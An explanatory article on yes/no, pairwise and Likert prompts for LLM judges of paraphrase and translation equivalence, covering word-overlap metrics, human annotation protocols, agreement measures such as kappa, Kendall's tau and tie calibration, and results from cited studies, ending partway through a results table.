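# Yes/No, Pairwise and Likert Prompts for LLM Judges of Text Equivalence

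## What is an LLM judge asked when it compares two texts?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to evaluate text in place of a human rater. In *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) write the process as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where x is the material to evaluate, C is the rest of the prompt, including the instructions, P is the model, and E is the resulting evaluation. C sets the judge's task. Given the same two sentences, one user may ask whether they mean the same thing, and another may ask for a score out of five.

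One narrow task for an LLM judge is to decide whether a paraphrase or translation keeps the meaning of its source. Developers of translation systems need this check whenever they change a system, and human raters can take weeks to do it. Plagiarism detection and search involve versions of the same problem.

### Why counting shared words fails

Take a sentence from a shop's website:

> The pharmacy does not open until noon on Saturdays.

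and two attempts to reword it:

> A: On Saturdays the pharmacy opens at midday.
>
> B: The pharmacy is open until noon on Saturdays.

Candidate A is faithful and Candidate B is wrong, although B looks closer to the original. A customer who trusts B will arrive at ten and find the door locked.

The older way to automate the check is to count shared words. In 2002 Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, proposed the best-known measure of this kind. It compares a candidate with one or more human reference texts. For runs of one, two, three and four words, it works out what share of the candidate's runs also occur in a reference (p₁ to p₄), then takes the geometric mean and multiplies it by a penalty for short candidates:

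BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is e^(1 − r/c) if the candidate's length c falls short of the reference length r, and 1 otherwise. With the pharmacy's own sentence as the reference, and ignoring capitals and full stops, the counts come out like this:

| Candidate | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (faithful) | 4/7 | 2/6 | 0/5 | 0/4 | 0 |
| B (wrong) | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 2/5 | 0.52 |

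The faithful candidate scores zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the source, and a geometric mean is zero if any of its terms is zero.

Papineni and colleagues say in a footnote that BLEU needs to match human judgement only on average over a test corpus, and that its scores for single sentences will often differ from human judgement. That is a fair defence, but averaging does not always solve the problem. In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn point out that BLEU cannot match a synonym unless a reference contains it, and that it barely constrains word order. The pieces of one 18-word translation could be shuffled in at least 40,320 ways without lowering its score. They also report that in the 2005 evaluation run by NIST, the US standards institute, the Arabic–English entry that human judges ranked first came sixth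 by BLEU. People had helped to produce that entry by choosing among machine translations of phrases and editing the result. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) concluded that automatic metrics can separate good translations from poor ones but not two of similar quality, which is the comparison developers usually need.

Researchers now deliberately build traps like Candidate B. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) contains 108,463 sentence pairs with high word overlap, some of them paraphrases and some not, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and the same phrase with the places swapped. *BERTScore* (2019), which introduced a metric that compares learned representations of words instead of the words themselves, reports that most automatic metrics perform almost at chance on one part of that collection. *-PLUIE* (Lemesle, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) used a French set built on the same principle.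 In one example, children have *boulotté* (gobbled) all the cakes. Replacing the verb with *mangé* (ate) keeps the meaning, while *boulonné*, which differs from the original by two letters, means they bolted the cakes down with hardware. The team tuned a cut-off for each of five similarity measures, including BLEU and BERTScore, to get the best balance of precision and recall. With those cut-offs, all five measures classified every pair as a paraphrase, which was correct about a third of the time.

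### Paraphrase, adequacy and strictness

Paraphrase is a relation between two texts in one language. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) gives the plain definition: the two carry the same meaning, though their words and structures may differ. Research on textual entailment, the study of what follows from what, supplies a sharper test, which *Paraphrase Identification with Deep Learning* (2022) describes: a reader can infer each text from the other. Candidate A passes. "The pharmacy opens late on Saturdays" fails, because it follows from the source but nobody could recover noon from it. The test also makes paraphrase symmetric, so the order of the two sentences should not matter. (For a model it may matter anyway. Lemesle and colleagues note that the score they compute from a model's yes/no probabilities need not be symmetric.)

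The word "paraphrase" is ordinarily used more loosely. In *What Is a Paraphrase?*, Bhagat and Hovy (2013) use the term "quasi-paraphrases" for wordings that convey approximately the same meaning. They accept a pair of sentences in which school buses "seat" 40 students and "cram in" 40, although only the second sounds like a complaint. Their 25 kinds of rewording even include changing "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" to "Google bought YouTube", and two annotators accepted an average of 70% of the rewordings of that kind they judged. Such pairs are not symmetric, since a purchase normally implies talks but talks do not imply a purchase. *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (2024) reports that no definition is universally accepted, and cites work that counts sentences as paraphrases if they merely appear in similar contexts.

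So "equivalent" is vague until someone says how strict to be. Candidate A is a very safe paraphrase, but "does not open until noon" hints that noon is late, while "opens at midday" does not. A novelist's translator might care about that difference, though a customer will not. Bhagat and Hovy think the useful standard depends on the application, and a prompt has to convey that standard. *PARAPHRASUS* (Michail, Clematide and Opitz, 2024) asked one model about the same pairs in three wordings: whether the sentences were "paraphrases", "semantically equivalent" or "expressing the same content". The wording alone changed how readily the model answered yes.

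Translation adds a second language and a direction. Suppose the pharmacy is in Lyon and its sign reads "Le samedi, la pharmacie n'ouvre qu'à midi." Candidates A and B are now two English translations. Raters are usually asked about adequacy, meaning how fully and correctly a translation carries the meaning of its source, and they answer by degree. The NIST judges chose among All, Most, Much, Little and None. They graded fluency separately, so candidate B's flawless English would not count towards its adequacy. They never saw the Arabic or Chinese originals. They compared each translation with a human reference translation in English, so their task was close to judging a paraphrase, except that the reference set the standard. LLM judges may work with or without a reference. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes reference-based evaluation from reference-free evaluation,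 in which the judge has only the source and general standards of quality to go by.

The direction of the comparison affects which translations pass. Lemesle and colleagues also studied translation into English from Nile, a formal language for stating network rules. The English versions usually contain details that the formal rule lacks, but the researchers hold that such a version can still be a good translation. A strict two-way test would reject it, so when they check a sentence against a Nile rule, they run the comparison once, with the rule as the reference.

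### One sentence, three prompts

The simplest prompt asks for a yes/no verdict on one candidate:

> Sentence 1: The pharmacy does not open until noon on Saturdays.
>
> Sentence 2: On Saturdays the pharmacy opens at midday.
>
> Do these two sentences mean the same thing? Answer "Yes" or "No".

A good judge answers "Yes" here and "No" when candidate B is the second text. These answers show whether each candidate counts as equivalent, which may be all someone needs to filter a dataset. They don't show how close a rejected candidate came. "The pharmacy opens late on Saturdays" and "The pharmacy sells umbrellas" would both get a "No".

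A pairwise prompt shows both candidates together:

> Source: The pharmacy does not open until noon on Saturdays.
>
> A: On Saturdays the pharmacy opens at midday.
>
> B: The pharmacy is open until noon on Saturdays.
>
> Which candidate better keeps the meaning of the source? Answer "A", "B" or "Tie".

The right answer is "A", and the judge can compare "opens at" with "open until" directly when choosing it. But the choice is only relative, so if the umbrella sentence replaced A, candidate B could well win even though it is wrong. "Tie" doesn't show whether the candidates are good either, since it covers two perfect candidates as well as two useless ones. Gu and colleagues describe a four-option version that splits the tie into "both good" and "both bad", and a two-option version that forces a choice.

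The last prompt asks for a graded score, in this case a Likert rating:

> Source: The pharmacy does not open until noon on Saturdays.
>
> Candidate: The pharmacy is open until noon on Saturdays.
>
> "The candidate keeps the meaning of the source." Answer with a number: 1 = strongly disagree, 2 = disagree, 3 = neutral, 4 = agree, 5 = strongly agree.

Candidate A should get a 5. Candidate B has the right shop, day and hour but reverses one relation between them, so it should get a low grade, though raters may disagree on how low. A rater who thinks about someone finding the door locked gives it a 1, and a rater who counts correct details might give it a 3. A grade can show that candidate B is closer to the truth than the umbrella sentence. It also lets users compare candidates that nobody put side by side, but they have to know how the judge interprets the scale. Two candidates that both get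 a 4 look tied, even if a direct comparison would favor one.

The label "Likert" also covers more than one question. In the prompt above, the judge rates its agreement with a statement, which is the original sense of the term. Gu and colleagues reprint a "Likert" prompt that runs from worst to best, and the NIST scale, also from 1 to 5, measures how much of the meaning survives. A model or a person might not give candidate B the same number on all of these.

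Yes/no verdicts and graded scores are both pointwise, meaning the judge sees each candidate on its own. Judges can also rank a whole list at once or pick from a set of options, but most work on equivalence uses the formats above.

### How people label the same material

Human raters, whose labels are used to test LLM judges, answer in much the same formats. For binary labels they mark each pair as a paraphrase or not, as the raters did for PAWS. The standard for a paraphrase can be very strict. Michail and colleagues took 338 sentence pairs that earlier raters had scored between 4 and 5 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 5. A semantics expert and a student then labelled each pair. Only 109 pairs, about a third, were labelled paraphrases in the end. The two annotators had disagreed on 56 pairs and could not settle 13 of those through discussion. The team recorded the 13 as non-paraphrases,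 reasoning that it is easier to argue for a difference than to prove there is none.

In a side-by-side preference task, people say which of two texts they like better. One dataset that Lemesle and colleagues use contains 516 such comparisons of revised paragraphs from scientific papers. Annotators chose option A in 44% of them and option B in 41%, and called the rest ties.

Translation research relies more on scores from 0 to 100. In direct assessment, a rater sees one translation and gives it one score. In MUSHRA, a method from audio testing, the rater scores several versions of the same item on one 0–100 scale, with bands labeled from "Bad" to "Excellent".

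Other protocols have the rater mark errors. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), an expert highlights each error and assigns it a category and a severity, and a formula turns the marks into a score. For candidate B, the expert would highlight "is open until noon" and call it a major mistranslation. Error Span Annotation (ESA) drops the categories. The rater marks the same words as a major error, then scores the whole translation from 0 to 100. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) attaches descriptions to the numbers, so that 0–20 means a violation of meaning and 25–40 a partial transfer with frequent misinterpretation. Raters could still place candidate B in either band. LLM judges also use these protocols, and *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) compares many prompts that have a model mark error spans.

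None of this gives a fixed standard, because even professionals often mark different errors. In an English–Russian test by Popov and colleagues, a professional linguist found on average only 47% of the error spans that another professional had marked under the same protocol. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) introduces a more detailed protocol for skilled translators and reports that they caught 90% of the errors that ESA raters had found in the yearly WMT translation contest. The ESA raters had caught 21% of the errors the translators found. The two groups differed in both skill and protocol, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

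The number of translations on the screen also affects how raters score them. Zouhar and colleagues had professional translators score ten English–Japanese translations of each document from 0 to 100, varying only whether they saw one, two, three or four at a time. When they saw two instead of one, the average score of each of the ten rose by between 5 and 11 points. When they saw three, the gap between two raters' scores for the same translation shrank from 20 points to 17, and the time per segment fell from 78 seconds to 54.

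If people's answers shift with the format, a model's may as well. Li and colleagues caution that a judge which gives one output a 5 and another a 4 will not always prefer the first when it sees both together. Finding out how the format affects a judge's agreement with people therefore requires a test that keeps the model, the sentences and the standard of strictness the same, which is hard to do. In the prompts that Lemesle and colleagues print for judging Nile translations, the yes/no version includes six worked examples while the pairwise and Likert versions include none, so a difference between the formats there could be partly due to the examples.

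## How can agreement be compared when the answers differ in form?

Even if a test holds the model, the sentences and the standard of strictness constant, the three prompts return different kinds of answer, such as "Yes", "A" and 84. Researchers have to convert these answers into a common form before they can tell which format came closest to the human raters, and the choice of conversion can decide the result.

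A small invented example shows how. Here are six attempts to reword "The pharmacy does not open until noon on Saturdays", with a score that human raters might give each one and the answers of one LLM judge in all three formats:

| Candidate | Human score (0–100) | Judge: same meaning? | Judge: score (0–100) | Judge: pairs won (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: On Saturdays the pharmacy opens at midday. | 100 | Yes | 95 | 5 |
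| B: The pharmacy is open until noon on Saturdays. | 25 | No | 84 | 2 |
| C: The pharmacy opens at noon on Saturdays. | 100 | Yes | 92 | 4 |
| D: The pharmacy opens at noon at weekends. | 50 | Yes | 80 | 3 |
| E: The pharmacy opens late on Saturdays. | 50 | No | 76 | 1 |
| F: The pharmacy sells umbrellas. | 0 | No | 5 | 0 |

In the pairwise format, the judge had to pick a winner in each of the 15 possible pairs. Its choices were consistent, so the last column shows all of them. A beat everything, C beat everything except A, and so on down to F. The judge made a different mistake in each format. In the yes/no format, it accepted D, which adds Sundays. In the Likert format, it scored B above D and E, and in the pairwise format it still preferred B to E.

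### Measures for yes/no verdicts

Testing the judge's verdicts against the human scores requires converting those scores to verdicts too. If a score of 80 or more counts as "same meaning", the raters accept A and C. The judge accepts A, C and D, which gives two true positives, one false positive (D), no false negatives and three true negatives.

Accuracy is the share of candidates on which the judge and the raters agree, here 5/6, or 0.83. Precision is the share of the judge's yeses that the raters also marked yes (2/3), and recall is the share of the raters' yeses that the judge also marked yes (2/2). F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.80.

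Accuracy can look high simply because one answer is rare. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, give the case of 100 items of which 10 deserve a yes. A judge that always answers "No" has an accuracy of 0.90 and has found nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the accuracy, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge and the raters answered independently but kept their overall shares of yeses. In the pharmacy example, the raters accept a third of the candidates and the judge accepts half, so pₑ = (1/3 × 1/2) + (2/3 × 1/2) = 0.5, and κ = 0.67. The judge that always answers "No" gets a kappa of 0.

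Cramér's V starts from the same counts. It is √(χ² / (N × (k − 1))), where χ² measures how far the counts are from those expected if the answers were independent, N is the number of candidates, and k is the smaller of the number of rows and the number of columns in the table of counts. It works for any number of categories, including three-way choices between "A", "B" and "Tie". But V measures association, which is weaker than agreement, so a judge that reversed every rater verdict would still get the maximum V of 1.

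With two categories on each side, V is the absolute value of the phi coefficient, which is 0.71 in the example. Rao and Callison-Burch show that Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations all reduce to phi on binary data, so a paper that lists all three reports the same number three times. Kappa equals phi only if the judge and the raters say yes equally often. In the example, kappa is 0.67 rather than 0.71 because the judge gave one more yes than the raters. Neither coefficient shows whether the errors are false positives or false negatives. Swapping the counts of the two leaves accuracy, F1, kappa and phi unchanged but swaps precision and recall. A test of verdicts therefore also needs precision and recall, or simply the four counts of true and false positives and negatives.

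Some answers don't fit the format because the judge refuses, hedges or returns something unreadable. A researcher can drop those items, count them as "No" or keep them as a third category. The choice changes what the result measures; dropping them, for instance, shows only how the judge does on items it answered. In a survey of 24 papers on LLM judges, Rao and Callison-Burch found that almost none presented their handling of such items as a deliberate choice. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) dropped every segment for which any of their four models returned an unreadable annotation, which removed 7.3% of one test set.

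### Measures for graded scores

Rank correlation measures whether the judge and the raters put the candidates in the same order. Spearman's version correlates the ranks. Kendall's version counts pairs: a pair is concordant if the judge and the raters prefer the same candidate and discordant if they prefer opposite ones. With C and D for those counts, and Tₕ and Tⱼ for pairs that only the humans or only the judge rate as tied, the common form is

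τ_b = (C − D) / √((C + D + Tₕ)(C + D + Tⱼ))

The judge's scores produce 11 concordant pairs and 2 discordant ones (B over D, B over E). The raters tie A with C and D with E, while the judge has no ties. That gives a τ_b of 0.64. Spearman's correlation is 0.79 on the same data.

Neither figure would change if the judge added 3 points to every score. In the example, the judge's scores average 72 and the raters' average 54. The intraclass correlation can take this difference into account. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between candidates, rather than from differences between scorers or from noise. One version ignores a constant offset between the judge and the raters and gives 0.76 here. The version for absolute agreement counts the offset as an error and gives 0.71. It is the better choice if someone will use the judge's score itself, but it requires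 both sides to use the same scale. For Likert ratings, which have only a few levels, Rao and Callison-Burch prefer an agreement coefficient such as weighted kappa, which can penalize a one-grade difference less than a four-grade difference.

### Converting one format into another

A cut-off turns a graded score into a yes/no verdict. With a cut-off of 50, the judge's scores accept everything except the umbrellas. Accuracy falls to 0.50 and kappa to 0.18, far below the results from the judge's own yes/no answers. With a cut-off of 90, the same scores accept only A and C, and accuracy is perfect. A researcher who picks 90 after looking at the human labels has fitted the cut-off to the test data.

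Subtracting one score from another also gives a preference. If A scores 95 and B scores 84, the preference is for A. Yes/No verdicts give a preference only when they differ. A "Yes" for C and a "No" for B imply that C is better, but two yeses or two noes imply only a tie. In the example, 9 of the 15 pairs have different verdicts.

Pairwise choices are relative, so they can't be converted into Yes/No verdicts. Candidate B's two wins don't show whether it is right or wrong. Likewise, human labels that record only which of two texts people preferred can't be used to test whether a judge's "Yes" is correct.

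Preferences are thus the one form that all three formats can reach, and the natural measure for them is pairwise accuracy. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, define it so that ties count:

pairwise accuracy = (pairs in the same order + pairs that both sides rate as tied) / all pairs

The judge's direct choices match the raters in 12 of the 15 pairs (0.80). They differ on B against E and on the two pairs the raters tied, which the judge cannot match because it must name a winner. The scores match in 11 pairs (0.73) and the verdicts in 9 (0.60).

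Older measures treated ties differently, and an example from Deutsch and colleagues shows how much that matters. The human scores for six translations are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1 and gets 14 of 15 pairs right. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and gets only 9 right, because it gives different scores to the four translations that humans rated equal. Yet a version of Kendall's τ that the WMT contest used for many years gives the second metric a perfect 1.0 and the first 0.78.

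### Tie calibration

Counting ties creates a new problem, because a metric that outputs long decimals almost never gives two translations the same score and so misses nearly every human tie. In the English–German data from WMT 2022, 53% of the pairs of translations of the same sentence had equal human scores, mostly because neither contained an error. One leading metric tied 0.7% of pairs, while GPT-4, prompted for a quality score, tied about 70%.

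Deutsch and colleagues proposed tie calibration to put such metrics on an equal footing:

1. Work out the difference between the scores of every pair of candidates.
2. Take each difference in turn as a threshold, ε, and treat every pair whose scores are no further apart than ε as a tie.
3. Compute the pairwise accuracy against the human labels for each ε.
4. Keep the ε that gives the highest accuracy, and report that accuracy.

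For the pharmacy scores, the search looks like this:

| Threshold ε | 0 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 11 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pairs (of 15) | 11 | 12 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 2 |

At 3, the judge's scores for A and C count as tied, which matches the raters. At 4, D and E become a correct tie as well. B's false win over D turns into a false tie, which costs nothing because the pair was already wrong. Any larger threshold starts to erase real differences. So the best ε is 4 and the calibrated accuracy is 13/15, or 0.87. (The ties don't add up to a ranking. B ties with D and D ties with E, but B still beats E.)

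The scores now agree with the human labels more often than the direct choices do, although none of the judge's answers have changed. The threshold was fitted to those labels, while the pairwise judge had no such adjustment. Even if it can answer "Tie", its own cutoff for a negligible difference isn't tuned afterwards to match the raters. Deutsch and colleagues defend fitting ε on the test data because it allows a fair comparison between metrics. That is reasonable when every competitor produces scores and gets its own best threshold, but less convincing when some produce choices instead.

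Fitting ε on separate data would make the comparison fairer, but the threshold may not carry over. When Deutsch and colleagues moved thresholds for one metric between the 2021 and 2022 WMT data, English–German accuracy changed by only about 2% (relative), but the Chinese–English thresholds did not transfer well. The team suspects this was because the share of human ties differed, at 23% in one year and 41% in the other.

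Putting the results for the pharmacy example together, with the best format for each measure in bold:

| Measure | Yes/no verdict | Pairwise choice | Graded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of verdicts, cut-off 50 | **0.83** | none | 0.50 |
| Accuracy of verdicts, fitted cut-off | 0.83 | none | **1.00** |
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.60 | **0.80** | 0.73 |
| Pairwise accuracy, tie-calibrated scores | 0.60 | 0.80 | **0.87** |
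| Kendall's τ_b | 0.74 | **0.79** | 0.64 |

Each format ranks first on at least one measure. Kendall's τ_b ranks the verdicts above the scores, the opposite of pairwise accuracy, because the verdicts never reverse a human preference and τ_b penalizes their many ties fairly lightly. The choice of measure can also change rankings on real data. Among 18 metrics that Deutsch and colleagues compared on the English–German set, the GPT-4 scores ranked first by τ_b, fifteenth by the older WMT version of τ and sixth by calibrated pairwise accuracy.

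Pairwise accuracy also needs a baseline. On that English–German set, a dummy metric that called every pair a tie reached 0.534, and the best real metric reached 0.605. In the pharmacy example, the same dummy would get 2 of the 15 pairs right. An accuracy of 0.60 could therefore be close to the state of the art on one dataset and poor on another.

### How well do people agree with one another?

Even an ideal judge will disagree with some raters if the raters disagree among themselves. Studies often report agreement among raters as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha works with any number of raters and several kinds of scale. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means systematic disagreement. Many researchers treat 0.667 as the minimum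 for even tentative conclusions.

Comparing labelling schemes fairly requires the same people to use all of them. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* acknowledges this about its own protocol, MQM and ESA, and says that cost was one reason for spending the effort on a larger dataset instead. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, did run such a test, comparing ordinary MQM with two side-by-side schemes. Professional translators marked MQM errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, or looked at two and said which was better without marking anything. The same three people judged each translation under all three schemes. Song and colleagues then reduced every answer to "better", "worse" or "tied" and computed alpha:

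| Scheme | Chinese–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked, one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Errors marked, two side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Choice between two, no errors marked | 0.24 | 0.24 |

All of these are low, probably in part because the team deliberately paired systems of similar quality. Showing two translations together helped, but the gain was at most 0.02 when raters only had to choose between them. The larger English–German gain came when raters compared the translations and marked errors at the same time. Song and colleagues suggest that raters who only choose must weigh accuracy, style and everything else in one step. The conversion of error scores into preferences may also matter. Two translations with marked errors tied only if their scores were identical, so one extra minor error in either counted as a preference.

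Side-by-side marking had a clearer effect on consistency. When the same error appeared in two Chinese–English translations, raters marked it the same way 67% of the time if they saw the translations together and 24% of the time if they saw them separately.

Almaghout and colleagues compared people with Gemini 2.5 Flash and three open-weight models on much more material, including a set of long web texts in 70 language pairs. They computed alpha on the scores themselves and found it below 0.667 in nearly every setting, for both people and models. The ESA scores from WMT 2025 covered 44 combinations of language pair and subject area. People agreed with one another significantly better than Gemini agreed with them in 20 of these combinations, and significantly worse in 8.

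Alpha among people was low except for English to Egyptian Arabic, where it exceeded 0.90 and the models' alpha with people was negative. About 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, not Egyptian Arabic, and the raters gave those a zero, as instructed. The models had the same instruction but gave high scores because the translations were accurate. For someone who only wants to know whether the meaning survived, the models' scores were arguably better. A high alpha among people can mean that they all followed one simple rule, and a judge can fail to apply that rule without misreading any sentence.

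Low human agreement is also hard to interpret. For English–Hindi and English–Thai, alpha between two rounds of human scoring was negative or close to zero, and Gemini agreed much better with one round than with the other. Almaghout and colleagues suspect that one of the human rounds was faulty. They also warn against concluding that a model can replace people because it agrees with them better than they agree with each other, since a model can easily do so when the human labels are weak.

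Raters who disagree about single sentences can still produce a stable ranking of systems. Arvan and Parde (2025), in *ReproHum*, repeated an earlier study in which people saw a question and two paraphrases and chose the one that better kept the meaning. The study compared four paraphrasing systems on 200 questions. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was a moderate 0.54. Yet the systems ranked in the same order as in the original study, with scores of 57, 1, −13 and −45 against the original 58, −6, −12 and −39. The correlation was 0.99, although a high correlation is easier to get with only four systems and such wide gaps at the top and bottom. An LLM judge could similarly rank systems well while making many mistakes on individual sentences, so researchers need to state which of the two they tested.

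### When people's own formats disagree

People's pairwise choices and pointwise ratings of the same texts don't always match either. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Translationese-index*, collected both for 150 pairs of English–Chinese translations. People judged the texts for translationese, the unnatural wording that often marks a text as a translation, and not for meaning. More than 30 translation students rated single texts from 0 to 5, with over ten raters for each text. Five other people chose the text with more translationese in each pair. The average ratings agreed with the majority choice in 60% of pairs with a three-to-two vote, 77% with a four-to-one vote, and 92% with a unanimous vote.

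Over all 150 pairs, the average human ratings matched the human choices 76% of the time. A judge that reproduced those ratings perfectly would therefore appear to be wrong about a quarter of the time if tested against the choices. Different people did the two tasks, so some of the mismatch may come from the people and not the format. Still, the form of the human labels can by itself give one output format an advantage, and it changes what counts as a good result. On the unanimous pairs, Qwen2.5-72B, asked to choose directly, matched the majority 85% of the time, which is 15 points short of perfect but only about 8 points short of the human ratings.

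### How pooled labels can mislead

Most studies merge several raters' answers into one label, by majority vote, mean or median, and then test the judge against that label. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can make a judge look better than people. The paper covers code summaries, code readability and commit messages (programmers' notes on their changes), not translations, but the problem applies to any merged label.

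In one dataset, six people scored how well each of 400 commit messages explained the reason for a change. On the half of the messages they disagreed about most, GPT-4's alpha with the median human score was 0.63, while the raters' alpha with one another was 0.40. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a median smooths out individual quirks and is therefore easier to agree with than another person's scores. To account for this, He and colleagues compared each rater with the median of the other five. The human figure rose to 0.57, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant.

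Selecting disputed items can also make a judge appear to outperform human raters when it doesn't. Items count as disputed because the raters disagreed on them, so the selection lowers the raters' measured agreement but not that of a scorer who played no part in it. On disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo beat the human baseline by 0.43 even after the correction for pooling. He and colleagues then put a human rater in the judge's place and let the other two raters determine which summaries were disputed. That rater also beat the human baseline, by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30.

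A pooled score for a whole dataset can also hide a judge's weakness. Across all 400 commit messages, GPT-4 scored 0.75, almost level with the held-out human's 0.78. But it scored only 0.58 on the 85 messages that all six people scored the same, where disagreement is hardest to justify. That figure may exaggerate the problem, because alpha tends to be low when nearly all the scores are alike.

He et al. propose a single number that uses the individual ratings. It measures how far the judge's score is from each person's score, on a scale where 0 is the distance of a random scorer and 1 is the typical distance between two people. Items get more weight when people agree closely on them, and none when people agree no better than a random scorer would. In their worked example, three people rate one item 5, 5 and 5, a second 4, 4 and 3, and a third 1, 3 and 5. The third item gets no weight, and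 a judge that rates the first two 4 scores 0.60. A result above 1 means only that the judge is closer to the raters than they are to each other, not that it is more often right.

Yes/no labels for paraphrases also involve pooling. Michail and colleagues recorded 13 disputed pairs as non-paraphrases, so a judge that answers "Yes" to one of them counts as wrong, even though one of the two annotators gave the same answer.

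## Which format agreed best when all three were tried?

No format agreed best with people in every test. The most direct test comes from Lemesle and colleagues, who gave yes/no, pairwise and Likert prompts to the same two models. Likert ratings matched people's preferences better than pairwise choices did on one of their datasets, but worse on another. Lemesle and colleagues scored the yes/no verdicts differently, so those can't be ranked against the other two formats.

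The comparison of formats was a by-product. The team wanted to test a score of their own, which they compute from the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No", and used the ordinary formats as baselines. A study designed to compare formats would have run each one on every dataset. This one left gaps:

| Task | Material | Where the labels come from | Formats tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| French paraphrase | 1,914 sentence pairs | A rule for building the pairs | Yes/no |
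| Nile to English | 436 sets of three English versions | People's scores from 0 to 100 | Yes/no (as verdicts), choice and Likert (as preferences) |
| Scientific revision | 516 instances | People's choices between two revisions | Choice and Likert (as preferences) |

The judges were Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3, a Meta model with 70 billion.

### What the judges had to compare

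The French pairs come from a set of 355 sentences, including the one about children and cakes. Each sentence has three variants, which replace its most important word with a synonym (*mangé*), a look-alike (*boulonné*) or a synonym of the look-alike (*fixé*, fixed in place). The original and its variants make six possible pairs. Lemesle and colleagues labelled two of them as paraphrases: the original with its synonym, and the look-alike with its synonym. The other four are non-paraphrases, so only 34% of the pairs are positive.

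The labels come from this rule, not from raters judging each pair. A judge's agreement with the labels therefore measures its agreement with the rule, which produces some odd items. For example, a sentence about children bolting cakes down counts as a match for one about children fixing cakes in place, though neither sentence makes much sense.

Nile is closer to ordinary translation, although its source is a formal language. English versions of the rule "for endpoint('guests') block service('file transfer')" include "Guests are not allowed to run file transfer services" and "Guests are not allowed to transfer files". People scored the English versions with the MUSHRA method. For the yes/no test, Lemesle and colleagues counted a translation as correct if its score fell in the "Good" or "Excellent" band. For the preference test, they needed only to know which version scored higher, or whether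 the two were tied.

The revision data come from an earlier study, *Identifying Reliable Evaluation Metrics for Scientific Text Revision* (Jourdan, Boudin and colleagues, 2025). Six models revised paragraphs from computer science papers according to an instruction, such as to improve the logical flow. Researchers then compared the revisions two at a time, judging whether each one followed the instruction, whether it was acceptable, and which of the two they preferred.

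That is a broader question than whether two texts mean the same thing. Most revisions should keep the meaning of the original, but some instructions ask the model to delete content, and a revision can lose because it is clumsily written. Results on this dataset are therefore only indirect evidence about judging equivalence.

### Yes/no verdicts

| Task | Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
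| French paraphrase | Phi-4 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| French paraphrase | Llama 3 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Nile to English | Phi-4 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Nile to English | Llama 3 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

A judge that always answered "No" would score 0.66 on the French task, which makes the models' accuracies less impressive than they look. The paper does not give Cohen's kappa for this task, but it works out at about 0.38 for Phi-4 and a little over 0.3 for Llama 3. Phi-4 accepted roughly 320 of the 643 paraphrases and about 180 of the 1,271 pairs that were not paraphrases. It did much better than the similarity measures, but using it to filter a dataset would have removed about half of the real paraphrases.

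Part of the reason may be the worked examples in the prompt. Four of the six have the answer "No", even though some of those pairs are close in meaning. In one, the first sentence says that a suspect had not disclosed what had happened to some children, and the second adds "or where they were". A model that matches the strictness of these examples could well reject a synonym with a slightly different meaning. The odd sentences about cakes probably contributed too.

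On Nile both judges did better, with an accuracy of 0.81 against 0.60 for a judge that always answers "Yes". However, the printed figures are slightly inconsistent. If 60% of the translations are correct, the precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 0.84 for Phi-4 and 0.85 for Llama 3. Depending on which figures are right, kappa is between 0.60 and 0.69, clearly above the French result. A precision of 0.86 still means that about one in seven accepted translations was bad. Lemesle and colleagues consider precision more important here because a bad translation could lead someone to configure a network incorrectly.

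These results cover only the translations that a Llama model wrote. The raters accepted about 90% of the translations by another model, Mistral, and only 54% of the original English statements that the Nile rules were derived from. A judge that always said "Yes" would have been about 0.90 accurate on the Mistral set. So the 0.81 depends heavily on which translations were tested, and it can't be compared with the 0.74 for French as if the two tasks were equally hard.

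### Choice against Likert

Lemesle and colleagues scored the other two formats by how often they reproduced a human preference, with a tie as a possible answer. For the Likert prompts, they compared the two candidates' grades and applied tie calibration.

| Task | Judge | Format | Pairwise accuracy | Cohen's kappa | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nile to English | Phi-4 | Choice | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
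| Nile to English | Phi-4 | Likert | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
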